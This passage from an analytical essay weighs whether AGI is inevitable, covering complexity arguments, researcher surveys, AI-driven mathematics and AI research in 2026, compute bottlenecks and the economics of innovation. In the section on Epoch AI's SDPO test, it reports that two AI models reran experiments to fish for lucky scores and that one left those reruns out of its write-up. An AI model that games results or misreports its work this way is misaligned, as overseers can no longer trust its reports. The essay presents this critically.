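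The word "intractable" therefore depends on an unproved assumption, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that no fast algorithm can solve every problem in NP even if it makes random choices. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, and it still stands in December 2026. A stronger assumption, however, has fallen. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem with $n$ variables, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose running time grows roughly as

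$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

which is slower than any such exponential but much faster than any polynomial.

This doesn't refute the theorem, which requires only that no polynomial-time method exists. It does undermine any simple inference from NP-hardness to exponential running time, and van Rooij and colleagues make a similar inference when they write that AI will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". The algorithm has no practical effect because, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

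The proof has a much more serious problem than its complexity assumption. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that Dr. Ingenia wants to learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on any data, including the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess. Natural images are structured too, with edges and repeated textures. A method could learn such patterns very well and still fail completely on Hirahara's puzzles.

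Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things AI can already do. The proof works just as well if "human-like behaviour" is replaced throughout with "recognizing the objects in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, yet neural networks have recognized those objects since 2012. Similarly, *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* observes that protein folding is NP-hard in general, but the proteins found in nature are a small and very orderly subset, which the AI system AlphaFold can handle.

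Hirahara's own paper suggests another objection. In his hard cases, Gaussian elimination, a textbook method for solving linear equations, easily finds a rule that fits the examples, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would also fit. The difficulty therefore comes from the limit $K$, and a developer who bought more memory would avoid it in exactly the cases the proof depends on. Van Rooij and colleagues could replace the limit with the assumptions behind modern cryptography, which imply that some functions are hard to learn at any program length. But they would still have to show that human behaviour is one of those functions, the step Guerzhoy says is missing.

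The theorem's low bar makes its conclusion look even less plausible. A language model that answers a question sensibly has produced one of the relatively few human-like replies among a vast number of possible strings of letters, which is far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that machines look human only in lenient tests, which is partly true. Bakshi cites studies in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tests of understanding other minds, and another in which models did much worse when researchers reworded the questions. But doing worse on reworded questions doesn't mean doing no better than chance.

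Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. Their argument against inevitability doesn't need the theorem. They say that a search is bound to succeed only if the searchers have a method that will find the goal in a realistic time, and that nobody has shown that AGI researchers have one. That is a reasonable standard for calling AGI inevitable, but it is too strict for calling AGI likely, since chipmakers never had a proof that they could keep shrinking transistors.

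### What surveys of researchers found

The most widely quoted survey on the route to AGI comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76 percent of the survey's 475 respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

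Salvaggio's title claims more than the answers to that question support, because the question wasn't about when AGI would arrive. Hassabis, for example, might have answered "unlikely" even though he expects AGI soon. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. Some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on reasoning problems as a current approach, while others may have thought only of training larger models on more text. AAAI published the results in March 2025, before most of the progress described here, and the respondents may well answer differently now.

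A larger survey did cover dates, and the forecasts depended heavily on the wording. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been nearly the same. Both groups answered on the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so their forecasts don't show whether AGI would arrive if people chose to stop.

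The 2047 forecast was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before. Forecasts that change this fast and depend this much on how questions are worded are weak evidence about what AGI requires, though they are better evidence that researchers disagree. That disagreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the remaining path is obvious.

### Failed predictions and better tests

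Skeptics have often said that language models would never do something, and a model has done it soon afterwards. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's models could explain this correctly within a year. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns English only by intercepting two people's messages, and argued that it could not help one of them use sticks to fight off a bear. Any current chatbot can offer reasonable advice on this. In his book, Larson treats Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to, as a major obstacle, but by the time the book appeared the best models were getting about 90 percent of them right.

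In a book published about three months before ChatGPT appeared, Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would never master open-ended conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. The prediction looks much less safe than it did in 2022, though it has not strictly failed, because a five-minute chat is not an open-ended conversation.

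This record is a reason to doubt any claim that a particular task is beyond present methods. It can't show that every such claim is wrong, because people remember the tasks machines have mastered and hear less about the ones machines still can't do. Sutskever's complaint about generalization and the problem of learning on the job are also harder to dismiss than a single trick question, because they concern how a system learns, not just what it can answer. Bakshi deserves credit for ending with five predictions, each tied to a type of benchmark and a result that would prove it wrong.

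Building AGI with today's methods would be the surest way to show that no insight is missing. Short of that, a developer could give a model an unfamiliar office job for six months, with no more instruction than a new employee would get and no engineers adapting it to the work. The model would have to improve with experience, remember what it had learned, and make serious mistakes no more often than its colleagues. If it succeeded in a wide range of jobs that the developer had not chosen, it would be very hard to argue that learning on the job or reliability still needed a breakthrough. If successive models kept failing in the same way while their scores on everything else rose, that would be good evidence that scaling alone could not fix the problem.

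## Whether AI systems can supply the missing research

The best new support for the inevitability claim came in 2026, when AI began to produce original research. Companies have always had to get new ideas by hiring talented people and hoping that one of them thinks of something. If AI models can produce those ideas, a company can buy more research by buying more computing power, much as it already buys better models through scaling. This would make the search for discoveries much faster, though it still couldn't produce a discovery that isn't there to be made.

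The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at intellectual work could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". AI researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one.

### When progress speeds itself up

Better AI makes the next improvement easier to look for, but the next improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Let $A$ measure how efficient a company's AI methods are, and suppose its computing power is fixed. A simple growth model is

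$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,A^{\phi-\beta}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$, and $k$ depends on how much computing power the company has. A 1 percent improvement in methods raises research output by $\phi$ percent, but it also raises the work needed for the next 1 percent by $\beta$ percent. Progress speeds up only if $\phi$ is greater than $\beta$.

Suppose the first doubling of $A$ takes 12 months, and each doubling raises research output by 40 percent and makes the next one take 20 percent more work. Then $\phi$ is about 0.49 and $\beta$ is about 0.26. The second doubling takes $12 \times 1.2/1.4$, or 10.3 months, the third takes 8.8, and ten doublings take five and a half years. Taken literally, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into seven years. Something would stop the process before then, but a company could complete a great many doublings first.

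If the two percentages are swapped, so that each doubling raises research output by 20 percent and makes the next one take 40 percent more work, the second doubling takes 14 months, the third takes over 16, and ten take 22 years. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion. But without AI, the same workforce would need about 70 years for those ten doublings, so AI can bring AGI much closer even without an explosion.

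*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a model of this kind to include bottlenecks. More capable AI may add little to research if AI can do only some of the work, or if the company runs short of data or of computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the work AI can't do. In its model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

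That share limits how much time AI can save. If a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of the work instantly, the project still takes 10 days. Making the AI faster at those tasks wouldn't help, but teaching it to do half of the remaining work instantly would cut the time to 5 days.

### The proofs of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish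 line". The result is therefore strong evidence of what an excellent mathematician and a model can do together, but less direct evidence of what the model could have done alone.

Claude had less mathematical help in August, when Anthropic asked it to try the same problem. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of Claude vet its approaches, while people mostly told it to "keep going" and "believe in itself". It didn't prove the hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function, but it raised the share of those zeros that are proven to obey it. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it, which Alpöge and a colleague did. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for those methods to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Alpöge's guidance may have mattered most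 in steering Claude towards better methods.

OpenAI's models had much less guidance on each problem. On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

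A 9 percent success rate on open problems is impressive when each attempt costs so little. In August, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem and complained that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. That complaint was fair in August, but the October figures show how many problems went unsolved in the later and larger set.

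People still chose the problems, and for the August results they prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. OpenAI has published the prompt behind one successful proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in enough effort. He also suspects that some "hard" problems have easy solutions that people missed because the problems' reputation put them off. If so, the proofs are less impressive intellectually, but the ability to find such solutions would be just as useful to a company looking for an idea others have overlooked.

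### How much of the laboratories' research AI does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, and it aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model had already carried out post-training on a smaller model called Luna. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful product.

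The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its share of research. METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would mean. Perhaps AI had made coding at least 23 times faster, but extra code was worth so little that researchers spent most of the time they saved on other things. Or perhaps AI had sped up coding much less, but extra code was so valuable that researchers chose to write a lot more of it. Neither explanation implies eight times as much research.

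Anthropic has also said that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about a project's direction, The Decoder reports. But a project may involve hundreds of small decisions about direction and only two or three that determine whether it is worth doing. Anthropic itself said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. If AGI needs a new paradigm, the few percent of decisions that people still make could include the most important one. OpenAI was also cautious, placing Sol below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

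The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

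The estimate is less certain than the headline suggests. It is based on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

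A small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by assigning AI models at random. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task with an obvious measure of success, but it shows that a newer model can make AI researchers noticeably faster at that kind of work.

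### Tests of whether AI can do original AI research

Epoch AI built a much harder test around a real discovery, a training method called SDPO that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced. When a model practises programming problems by reinforcement learning, it usually learns only whether each attempt succeeded. With SDPO, it also learns from written feedback, such as the error message a failed program produces, which gives the model much more information about where it went wrong.

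In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as SDPO without having seen the SDPO paper. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

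Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. A company that can't trust a model's reports on its experiments has to pay people to check them, which cancels part of the saving.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither model fully matched its results. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

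This test supports only limited conclusions. Epoch AI chose one method, and chose it because it had worked. Many human researchers would also fail to invent something as good as SDPO with the same budget, but the test had no human comparison group to show how many. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic can do internally, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. Owen and Bye also say that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

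Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested judgment more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave each to Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent with $3,000 of model use, extra money for experiments, and six days. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles its training data. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers on the scale conference reviewers use.

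They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, although most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their opening ideas were also good and resembled those the human authors had started with.

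The agents went wrong mostly in how they responded when an idea failed. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets, then spent its remaining days arguing that no good solution existed. Both used less than half their model budget. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

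Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they acknowledge. To check whether their software was limiting Opus, the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. Sol found better data and spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but it failed in much the same way.

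Both studies tested models that companies have since surpassed, and on current trends their scores may soon be out of date. Newer models still fall short in ordinary professional work, at least. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

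It seems odd that one model could help prove the Riemann hypothesis while another from the same company couldn't write an acceptable conference paper. Part of the explanation is that a computer can check a formal proof almost instantly and for very little money, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that works. This easy checking also makes reinforcement learning effective in mathematics.

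Experiments in AI research are less reliable than a Lean checker, which accepts only valid proofs. Suppose that 1 in 100 new training ideas works, and that a quick experiment always detects a good idea but also makes 5 percent of the useless ones look good. Out of 100 ideas, the good one and about five useless ones will pass, so only about one apparent success in six is real. Testing more ideas doesn't improve this ratio, and a model that repeats experiments until it gets a lucky result makes it worse. Larger experiments improve it, but they are expensive, and some ideas that help a small model are useless in a large one.

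Mathematics can lose its advantage when people have to check the proofs. In August, Alpöge announced a proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a question mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that the nearly 100-page paper, written using Claude, was "so poorly written" that other experts could expect to have a hard time with it.

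Choosing the question is also difficult. Mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 4,000 problems precisely enough for a model to start work, but nobody has stated "make a model learn from experience as a new employee does" in a form that a computer can check. A researcher has to decide which experiment would be informative, what counts as success, and when to abandon the whole approach, which is where Kirgis and colleagues' agents did worst.

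But a lot of AI research does have a clear score, such as how fast a training program runs. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of a small language model. They say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-defined scores. If it depends mostly on raising scores, success in mathematics may carry over quite well to AI research.

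AI might also learn to judge research. AI reviews of the two failed papers identified many of the same faults as the human authors, so companies could try using such reviews as a training signal. But both papers were bad, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted any draft, so these results don't show whether AI can tell good research from bad or would reject everything.

### Whether computing power for experiments is the bottleneck

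Even a brilliant AI researcher has to test ideas, and the tests need chips that a company could otherwise use to train models or serve customers. The debate is about how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $L$ is research labour, by people or AI, and $C$ is computing power for experiments, one standard formula for research output is

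$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $R = \sqrt{LC}$. Suppose $L$ and $C$ both start at 1 and only labour increases.

| Increase in research labour | Research output if $\sigma$ = 0.5 | If $\sigma$ = 1 | If $\sigma$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
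| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |

A million AI researchers would barely double the pace of research without more chips if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is low, whereas a high elasticity would let thinking replace most experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, the two were complements, with an elasticity below 1. These estimates leave the question open, because the data covers only four companies and the result depends on which experiments matter.

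Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its study of Anthropic, uses the middle case. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress also comes from companies training with more computing power each year, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for AI to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about twelve times, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

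The calculation assumes that computing power for experiments didn't grow unusually fast. Tadepalli questions this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour and $C$ is computing power. If only labour increases, it has to reach about 3.5 times its original level to double the pace of progress. If computing power also doubles, labour only has to double. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent rather than 80 percent. This correction seems reasonable if Anthropic did expand its experiments this way, though AI would deserve some credit for making the extra chips worth using.

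Limits on experiments also change the feedback condition. In the accelerating example, each doubling of efficiency raised research output by 40 percent. If each doubling instead raises only labour by 40 percent, Tadepalli's formula multiplies output by $1.4^{0.55}$, an increase of about 20 percent, which offsets the 20 percent rise in difficulty. Every doubling then takes about a year, and there is no explosion. More efficient methods might also make experiments cheaper, which would restore some of the acceleration.

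Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. A doubling of the pace doesn't prove that $\phi$ is greater than $\beta$. In the slowing example, a new tool that made all research twice as fast would cut the second doubling from 14 months to seven, but the third would take about eight and the fourth more than nine. Telling a lasting acceleration from a large one-time gain would require several more years of data or access to the redacted analysis.

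If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, AI systems that do research will make companies want even more chips, because there will be more good ideas to test on each one. Anthropic and its rivals would then need customers or lenders to pay for the chips, and the speed of AI research would still depend on how much money AI earns.

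## Whether profit rewards AGI or something short of it

AI developers can pay for research out of sales only if they keep enough of the value their models create, and customers may end up with nearly all of that value. Even if developers keep enough, the products that earn the most might need research that doesn't lead to AGI.

### Why companies underinvest in new knowledge

Appropriability is how much of an invention's value its developer can keep as profit. It tends to be low for new knowledge, and the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained why around 1960.

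*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. A buyer can also copy it cheaply and sell it to everyone else. If a company uses the information itself instead, its products will reveal part of it, and employees will take more with them when they change jobs. Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, one inventor discovers through elaborate tests that a metal resists high heat, which prompts another to test chemically related metals. The second inventor has used the first one's discovery, but a patent system that charged for every such hint would be impossibly complicated.

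Arrow concluded that a free market would spend too little on research, especially on the most basic kind. The results of basic research are mainly useful to other researchers, and it is hard to charge them or to predict how much they will benefit. Basic research is also risky, and a company can't insure against failure without weakening its own incentive to succeed.

Nelson added in his 1959 paper that nobody knows beforehand where basic research will be useful. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some birds a weakened strain. They later survived a dose that would normally have killed them, which led Pasteur towards a general method of vaccination. A company with one product can seldom profit from such a surprise, but a company with dozens has a better chance.

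In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his original paper but thought he and Arrow had been wrong to treat the uncertainty of research as a matter of known odds. Often the people involved had not even imagined the path their work eventually took, so they could not have given it a probability. Nelson had also come to see that a lot of basic research is done with practical problems in mind, citing computer science as an example.

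Both of Nelson's arguments imply that companies have more reason to fund basic research in AI than in most fields. A discovery about how neural networks learn can reach customers within months. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon can also use it in search, office software, advertising and cloud computing, so they are the kind of broad company that Nelson expected to support basic research. Private companies do fund some basic research, though probably too little. The economist Akcigit estimated a model from French firms' research spending and found that a uniform tax credit for research can make matters worse by oversubsidizing applied work.

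Arrow also found a possible bias against major inventions, which would weaken the incentive to develop AGI. Suppose that a product costs $60 to make and that customers buy $100 - p$ units when the price is $p$ dollars. Competing firms sell 40 units at $60 each. An inventor who cuts the cost to $40 can charge them a royalty of $20 a unit and earn $800, which is 80 percent of the $1,000 that society could gain if the product sold at its new cost. If the inventor cuts the cost to $10, the most profitable royalty is $45. The price falls to $55, sales rise to 45 units, and the inventor earns $2,025, which is 62 percent of the possible $3,250 gain. The bigger invention earns more, but its owner receives a smaller share of the possible gain, so a very expensive breakthrough can be worthwhile for society but unprofitable for the company that makes it.

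A monopolist has even less reason to invent. In the same example, a company that controlled the whole market would already be earning $400, so the bigger invention would add only $1,625 to its profit. This may partly explain why Google, with a highly profitable search business to protect, was slower than OpenAI to release a chatbot.

### How much innovators keep

The best-known economy-wide estimate of appropriability comes from Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits are what innovators earn above the normal return on their investment, allowing for risk. Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001. Margins widened only a little when productivity grew faster, which suggests that innovators kept only a small share of the value they created.

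Nordhaus's model has two main quantities. Innovators keep a fraction $\alpha$ of the gain at first, and competition erodes this advantage at a rate of $\lambda$ a year. If $\delta$ is the discount rate minus the growth rate of the economy, innovators' share of the total value is

$$\frac{\alpha\,\delta}{\lambda + \delta}.$$

Nordhaus put $\alpha$ at about 7 percent, $\lambda$ at 20 percent and $\delta$ at 7 percent. These rounded figures give 1.8 percent. Nordhaus's central estimate is 2.2 percent, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 percent. Customers received almost all the rest through lower prices.

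These numbers are less exact than they look. Nordhaus took the rate of erosion from research on patents because he could not estimate it from his data. A version of the model that tracked profits from year to year gave impossible results, including negative rates of erosion. The broad conclusion is more reliable, since excess profits came to roughly half a percent of output whichever rate he assumed. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the estimates to major industries and reached the same conclusion.

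American companies spend $463 billion a year on research and development, against $138 billion from the public sector, according to the online essay *R&D is a Huge Externality*. This spending can make sense even though innovators keep so little, largely because Nordhaus doesn't count an ordinary return on investment as part of what they keep. A company that spends $100 billion and earns an ordinary return on it has no Schumpeterian profit, but it still had a good reason to spend the money. An estimate of 2.2 percent therefore doesn't mean that innovators can't cover their costs.

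Nordhaus expected information businesses to do especially badly because information is expensive to produce and nearly free to copy. Imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had once required many scholars and a publishing house, but by 2004 people could get an encyclopedia online for free. He also estimated that if internet-era companies could keep only 7 percent of the value they created, faster innovation would justify adding about $410 billion to their market value. Investors had added trillions in the late 1990s.

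That explained the dot-com crash well but was a poor guide to the success of Google, which first sold shares to the public four months after Nordhaus's paper appeared and whose parent company is now worth trillions of dollars. Anyone could offer a search engine, but Google had the best results, the most advertisers and a place on most people's browsers and phones. AI developers would need similar advantages to keep a much larger share of the value they create than Nordhaus's average.

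### Price competition among AI developers

The price of any given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Falling prices don't hurt developers if their costs fall just as fast, and much of this drop came from better chips and more efficient models. But some of it came from competition. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its o3 reasoning model by 80 percent, when Google and DeepSeek were offering strong models for much less.

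Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what developers can charge for all but their newest models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, and charged less than 4 percent of OpenAI's price.

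Part of this catching up is independent work. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on government support for computing, points out that knowing something can be done is a big step towards discovering how. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users, but the model's release still showed that training a model to reason at length worked.

Rivals can also copy a model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 turning a small Meta model into a passable imitation of one of OpenAI's, using 52,000 examples that the OpenAI model had helped write. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This is an unusually pure case of Arrow's problem, because an AI developer sells information, and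 a competitor could train on any answer it sells. But Berkeley researchers found in 2023 that low-cost imitations picked up a stronger model's style much better than its knowledge.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them "kind of like Uber and Lyft", which make money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple. Passengers can compare the two ride apps in seconds, and programmers can switch between AI models nearly as easily. Uber, founded in 2009, did not report an annual operating profit until 2023. A company with $895 billion of spending commitments would find it very hard to wait that long.

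The comparison overlooks that a small improvement can be worth far more in an AI model than in a taxi ride. If one model fails at 10 percent of its tasks and another at 5 percent, and each failure costs $100 to fix, the better model saves an average of $5 a task, which may be far more than either model costs to run. This may be why Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while cheap alternatives were widely available. But a developer can charge this premium only while its model is ahead, so it has to keep paying for new research.

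Some of the value goes to Nvidia rather than to AI developers or their customers. More than half of what Nvidia's customers paid for its chips in mid-2026 was profit, so for now it appears to be better at capturing the value it creates than the companies that train the models. That profit supports AGI research only to the extent that Nvidia invests it there, as it did with the $30 billion it put into OpenAI.

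### When a small share is enough

Defenders of the inevitability claim can reply that even a small share of the savings from AGI would be enormous. If AGI did half of the world's paid work and so saved about $30 trillion a year, Nordhaus's 2.2 percent would come to $660 billion a year, nearly ten times Anthropic's current annual revenue. All of it would be profit above the normal return.

Developers could also keep more than 2.2 percent of the value if their lead lasted. Suppose the leading developer keeps 30 percent at first, which is far more than Nordhaus found but plausible for a product nobody else has. Under the same formula, its long-run share depends mostly on how quickly rivals catch up.

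| Time for rivals to erode half of the advantage | Developer's share of the total value | Average profit on $30 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1% | $300 billion |
| 3.5 years | 8% | $2.3 trillion |
| 35 years | 23% | $7 trillion |

The first row resembles today's market, where rivals usually take months to catch up. The third row would require something new, such as AI that improves itself so quickly that a company a few months ahead keeps extending its lead. A developer might also prolong its lead by using its best models internally and never selling access to them, because rivals then couldn't train on the models' answers. It would then have to earn money from what the models produced, such as drugs or software.

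Even the first row would justify a lot of research, so low appropriability is a weak objection to the claim that somebody would want to build AGI, but a stronger one to how companies are now paying for the search. With a four-month advantage, nearly all the excess profit arrives in the first year or two after a breakthrough. A company that has borrowed for a decade beforehand has very little time to earn that money back, and if two or three rivals make the breakthrough at the same time, each may earn only an ordinary return.

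### Refining what works or exploring something new

Companies must also choose what kind of research to fund. In 1991 the organization theorist James March described this as a trade-off between exploiting what an organization already knows and exploring what it doesn't. Refining a known method usually brings returns sooner and more reliably, so organizations that base decisions on their recent results tend to explore too little.

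It is hard to prove that companies neglect long-term research, because nobody can observe the projects they never started. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) got round this in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* by studying cancer drugs. Regulators normally want evidence that a drug extends patients' lives, which takes much longer to collect when patients are expected to survive for many years. A biotechnology company paid for a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

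The same pattern appears in cancer trials run between 1973 and 2011. Almost 12,000 were for patients whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body, about 10 percent of whom survive for five years. About 6,000 were for patients with localized cancer, whose five-year survival rate is about 70 percent. Only around 500 tested ways of preventing cancer.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers might simply offer scientists fewer promising ideas. They looked at blood cancers, for which regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, meaning an early sign such as a patient's blood cell count, in place of survival. Trials for these cancers can be short even if patients live a long time, and companies did not neglect the patients with better prospects. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), a summary of the study, reports that survival improved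 between 1973 and 2003 for patients with both the more deadly and the less deadly blood cancers. For other cancers, the gains were concentrated among the most deadly.

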